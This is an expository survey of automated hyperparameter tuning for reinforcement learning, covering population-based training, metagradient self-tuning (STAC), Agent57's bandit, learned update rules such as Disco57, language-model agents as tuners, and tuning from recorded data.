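Even with a larger population, population-based training can fall behind random search in long runs. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*. Lowering the learning rate often raises the return at once, because the agent's policy changes less erratically and the agent refines what it already does. Agents with low rates then win the next comparison, and the others copy them. Soon every agent has a low rate and roughly the same weights, and none can find a better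 policy. Comparing the agents less often avoids this, but leaves bad settings in place for longer.

Their method, MF-PBT, splits 32 agents into four groups of eight. The fastest group compares its agents every million steps and the slowest every 50 million. Some of the weaker agents can also copy from other groups. They copy both weights and hyperparameters from a better agent in a slower group, but only weights from a better agent in a faster group, so that hyperparameters that favor short-term gains don't spread. MF-PBT reached higher final returns than earlier population methods on Brax robots. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) uses restarts instead.

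The time between comparisons therefore needs tuning, as do the number of agents, the share to replace and the size of the changes. Doulazmi and colleagues chose 32 agents after finding in preliminary experiments that 32 worked much better than 16.

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models, where a run takes so much compute that eight agents is a large population. In one experiment, every method started from a deliberately poor setting, and the population's median learning rate fell from 0.0001 to 0.000027. The median minibatch size rose from 24 to 80, but minibatch size has no effect under RLOO, one of the learning methods used, so part of the change may be random drift. The final value of a setting in a population is therefore weak evidence that the setting mattered.

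### What a population's result is worth

When population-based training copies its best agents, it spreads the results of lucky runs as well as good hyperparameters. Doulazmi and colleagues tested this by keeping the hyperparameters fixed, and copying the best agents still raised performance considerably. Some of the method's advantage over fixed hyperparameters may therefore come from discarding unlucky runs.

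Population-based training copies weights between agents as it tunes, so replaying the hyperparameter schedule it finds on new seeds, without those weights, can do far worse. Someone who needs a single good policy for one robot can avoid this problem by keeping the best agent. Someone who wants a setting to reuse, say for PPO in a hundred different buildings, needs to know how well it works when training starts from scratch.

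A population's learning curve also overstates data efficiency if it counts only one agent's steps. In the longest experiment by Doulazmi and colleagues, the simulated humanoid is reported to have trained for 3 billion steps in about 30 hours, at roughly a million steps a second. At that speed, 3 billion steps would take 50 minutes, so the figure must count the steps of one agent. The 32 agents together used about 96 billion steps, 32 times as many as a per-agent curve would show.

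When the algorithm has a replay buffer, two variants waste less data. SEARL stores experience in one buffer that all the agents learn from. AdaQN ranks agents by their temporal-difference error instead of their returns, which also saves data. Both still train several networks at once, and on a physical system the agents would have to take turns.

### Tuning by gradient within one run

A single agent can also adjust its own hyperparameters. The *metagradient* method treats some of them as quantities to learn, in the same way as the network's weights. Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, use two loss functions, where a loss is a number that training tries to reduce. The inner loss trains the weights $\theta$ and depends on the adjustable hyperparameters $\eta$. The outer loss judges the result. With step sizes $\alpha$ and $\alpha_\eta$, each round has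 two updates:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{inner}}(\theta;\eta)$$

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta - \alpha_\eta\,\nabla_\eta L_{\text{outer}}(\theta'(\eta))$$

The first step is an ordinary training update. The second computes how a slightly different $\eta$ would have changed the new weights, and so the outer loss, and moves $\eta$ in the direction that would have lowered that loss.

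Suppose a network has one weight, $\theta = 1$, whose ideal value is 3. The inner loss is $\tfrac12\eta(\theta-3)^2$, with $\eta = 0.5$ and step size $\alpha = 0.1$. The first update moves the weight to $1 + 0.2\eta = 1.1$, so a larger $\eta$ would have brought it closer to 3. If the outer loss is $\tfrac12(\theta'-3)^2$, where $\theta'$ is the updated weight, its slope with respect to $\eta$ is $(1.1-3)\times 0.2 = -0.38$, so the second update raises $\eta$.

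Zahavy and colleagues applied this to IMPALA, an algorithm that trains a policy and a value estimate on data from many machines. Their agent, STAC, adjusts the discount factor, λ, the weights of the value, policy and entropy terms in the loss, and a coefficient for learning from slightly outdated data. A second agent, STACX, adds two extra policies with their own discount factors and loss weights, used only to help the network learn useful features.

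Automated tuning raised the median normalised score on 57 Atari games from 243% to 364% after 200 million frames. This gain is attributed to STAC in the abstract and to STACX in the results section. Scores rose steadily as the agents adjusted more hyperparameters. By 2020, MuZero had already reached 731% in the same number of frames, but STACX used no planning or replay buffer. On the DeepMind Control Suite, STAC raised the average score from 217 to 389 out of 1,000 with joint readings and from 108 to 202 with camera images.

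The tuning uses no extra interactions with the environment, because the agent learns its weights and hyperparameters from the same data. It also adds only modest computation. This is a large advantage over hyperparameter searches and population-based methods for someone with a physical system and one chance to train.

The method still leaves much to the user, because the outer loss has its own discount factor and loss weights, which Zahavy and colleagues set by hand. STACX's main discount factor settled at 0.995, the value they had chosen for the outer loss. The hand-set loss weights also act as upper limits. STAC multiplies each one by a number between 0 and 1, starting at 0.99, so an entropy coefficient set to 0.01 can fall during training but can't exceed 0.01. Adkins and colleagues found that the best entropy coefficient for PPO reached 0.1 on some robots.

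Gradients also can't adjust hyperparameters such as batch size, update period or network width, which are integers and shape the computation. Some of these were among the least consistent hyperparameters in the large Atari study. Zahavy and colleagues re-tuned the learning rate and the discount factor when they moved from Atari to the Control Suite, and stress that STACX is "not a fully parameter-free algorithm".

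STACX was less sensitive to its hyperparameters than IMPALA. In tests on five Atari games with five values of the discount factor, which was varied in the outer loss for STACX and in the ordinary loss for IMPALA, STACX scored higher in 72% of the cases. Some of that lead reflects a better agent overall rather than lower sensitivity. On James Bond and Chopper Command, a lower discount factor hurt both agents, though it hurt STACX less.

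### Agent57's choice of discount and exploration

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) uses trial and error, whereas STAC uses gradients. It trains one network to represent 32 policies, each with its own discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999, and its own weight on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. At the start of every episode, a small program picks which policy to play.

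That program solves a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It scores each policy by its average return plus a bonus that is larger for policies it has seldom tried. During training, it uses the policy with the highest score in about half of the episodes and picks one at random in the rest. It bases the scores on only the last 160 episodes, because a policy that was useless early in training may be the best one later.

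Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human reference score on all 57 Atari games. Skiing shows what the bandit contributed. The game gives its reward only at the end, as a penalty for time and missed gates, so the agent has to look very far ahead. R2D2, which Agent57 builds on, beat the human score on Skiing with a discount factor of 0.9999, but that value made it very unstable on the other games. No single fixed value worked well for every game. Agent57's bandit quickly settled on high discount factors for Skiing, mostly chose low ones with a large exploration bonus on Hero, and moved from low to high during training on Beam Rider and James Bond. DreamerV3's fixed discount factor of 0.997 may well be one reason it scored worse than random play on Skiing.

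The researchers also tested the bandit without Agent57's other parts by adding it to a version of R2D2, where it chose only the discount factor. The median normalised score rose from about 1,458% to 2,358%, and the number of games above human level rose from 52 to 54. This is good evidence that choosing the discount factor for each game helps on its own.

Each of the bandit's trials is also a training episode, so it counts toward the data budget, but that budget was very large. Agent57 passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for Skiing, which is 390 times the standard budget and about 41 years of continuous play. In the two hours of play that the Atari 100k benchmark allows, an agent with five-minute episodes would play 24 of them, too few to try each of the 32 policies once.

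Agent57 still has settings of its own, such as the list of 32 pairs, the length of the bandit's memory and how often it picks at random. The researchers also doubled the length of the network's training sequences after finding that this helped on Solaris, and they measured each improvement on ten hard games from the same 57. Agent57 therefore adapts to each game using a design that people had already tuned on Atari.

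### Learning the update rule itself

STAC adjusts a few numbers in a formula that people wrote. Several teams have tried to learn the formula itself. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) presents an entire update rule, including what the agent should predict, that was learned only from toy environments. Agents trained with this rule then reached what the paper calls non-trivial performance on Atari.

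Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched over loss functions built from simple mathematical operations, so people can read the losses the search finds. Starting from scratch, the search rediscovered the temporal-difference error. Starting from DQN, it found two variants that did well on control tasks, grid worlds and Atari games not used in the search. Both resemble methods that researchers had recently designed to stop DQN from overestimating values.

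*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) learned the objective within each training run. On 57 Atari games, it was slower than IMPALA at first but well ahead by the end of training at 16 billion frames, 80 times the standard number. An agent that learns its objective during training needs extra experience to do so in every new environment.

DeepMind's *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), the largest project of this kind, separates discovering a learning rule from using it. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) summarise the method in *disco rl*. A *meta-network* takes an agent's predictions and rewards and produces the loss that trains the agent. The meta-network starts out random, so the first agents learn nothing sensible. Hundreds of agents train in parallel with the same meta-network, each in its own environment.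 The system estimates how well they do and how changing the meta-network would have improved them, then adjusts it. After discovery, new agents can use the finished rule in other environments.

The researchers produced two versions of the rule:

| Rule | Training environments | Unseen test benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

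According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the learned rule Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, where 1 is human level, and beat earlier hand-designed rules. The rule was learned on those same games, so its score is like one obtained by tuning settings on the test environments.

The unseen benchmarks are a better test of transfer because they differ greatly from Atari. Sokoban, for example, is a puzzle about pushing boxes. Oh and colleagues report that the rule performs well there and also works for agents with much larger networks and data budgets than those used in discovery. Disco103, which learned from more varied environments, was stronger than Disco57. If that trend continues, a rule learned on enough environments might need little adjustment in a new one.

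Users can apply the finished rule in a single run without repeating its discovery. A fair comparison with PPO should count the interactions used for that discovery, but also the years of human experiments that produced PPO's usual values. The learned rule replaces the loss function, so users no longer have to choose settings such as the loss weights. They still have to choose a learning rate, a network size and a number of updates per step, and good scores on new benchmarks don't show how much they would gain by tuning those. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a severe lack of comparisons between the different ways of learning such rules, so it is also unclear which approach performs best for the computation it uses.

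### Language-model agents

A language-model agent can tune an algorithm much as a person would, by starting a run, reading the learning curves, changing the hyperparameters and trying again. Each trial uses as much data as it would in random search, so the agent is worthwhile only if it needs fewer trials or finds problems that a numerical search would miss.

None of the 441 MBPO runs worked, because the learned model predicted rewards near zero and no listed hyperparameter could correct that. A tuning program that receives only returns cannot detect this problem. An agent that can read the code and print the predicted rewards might, and it could then change how the model scales its targets. That would be more debugging than tuning, similar to how Karten and colleagues' coding agents tested rewritten simulators piece by piece.

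Familiar benchmarks are a poor test of how well a language model can tune hyperparameters, because tuned PPO settings for Cartpole, Pong and the simulated ant are public and may have been in the model's training data. An agent that picks a good learning rate for Cartpole on its first attempt may be reproducing a published value. A fairer test would use environments created after the model's training ended and give random search the same number of runs as the agent. The choice of language model and the instructions it receives would count as settings of the tuning method.

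### Tuning from recorded data

Some users have records of a system but can't run even one trial on it. They can train a model of the system on those records and run the trials in the model, without interacting with the real system. Any of the search programs would then work, since the model serves as a simulator.

The setting that performs best in the model may not perform best on the real system. A model that predicted rewards near zero, as MBPO's did, would make every setting look equally bad. The records cover only what the old controller did, so the model is least reliable for the unfamiliar actions a new policy is likely to try. The model's own size and training length also have to be chosen, and held-out records can't confirm its ranking of settings.

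Loon's engineers could model a balloon's flight without learning the physics from data, an advantage many users lack. The balloon's actions also didn't affect the wind, so a record of past winds remained valid for any new policy. A building's temperature record doesn't remain valid in this way, because the old controller's heating decisions affected the temperatures.
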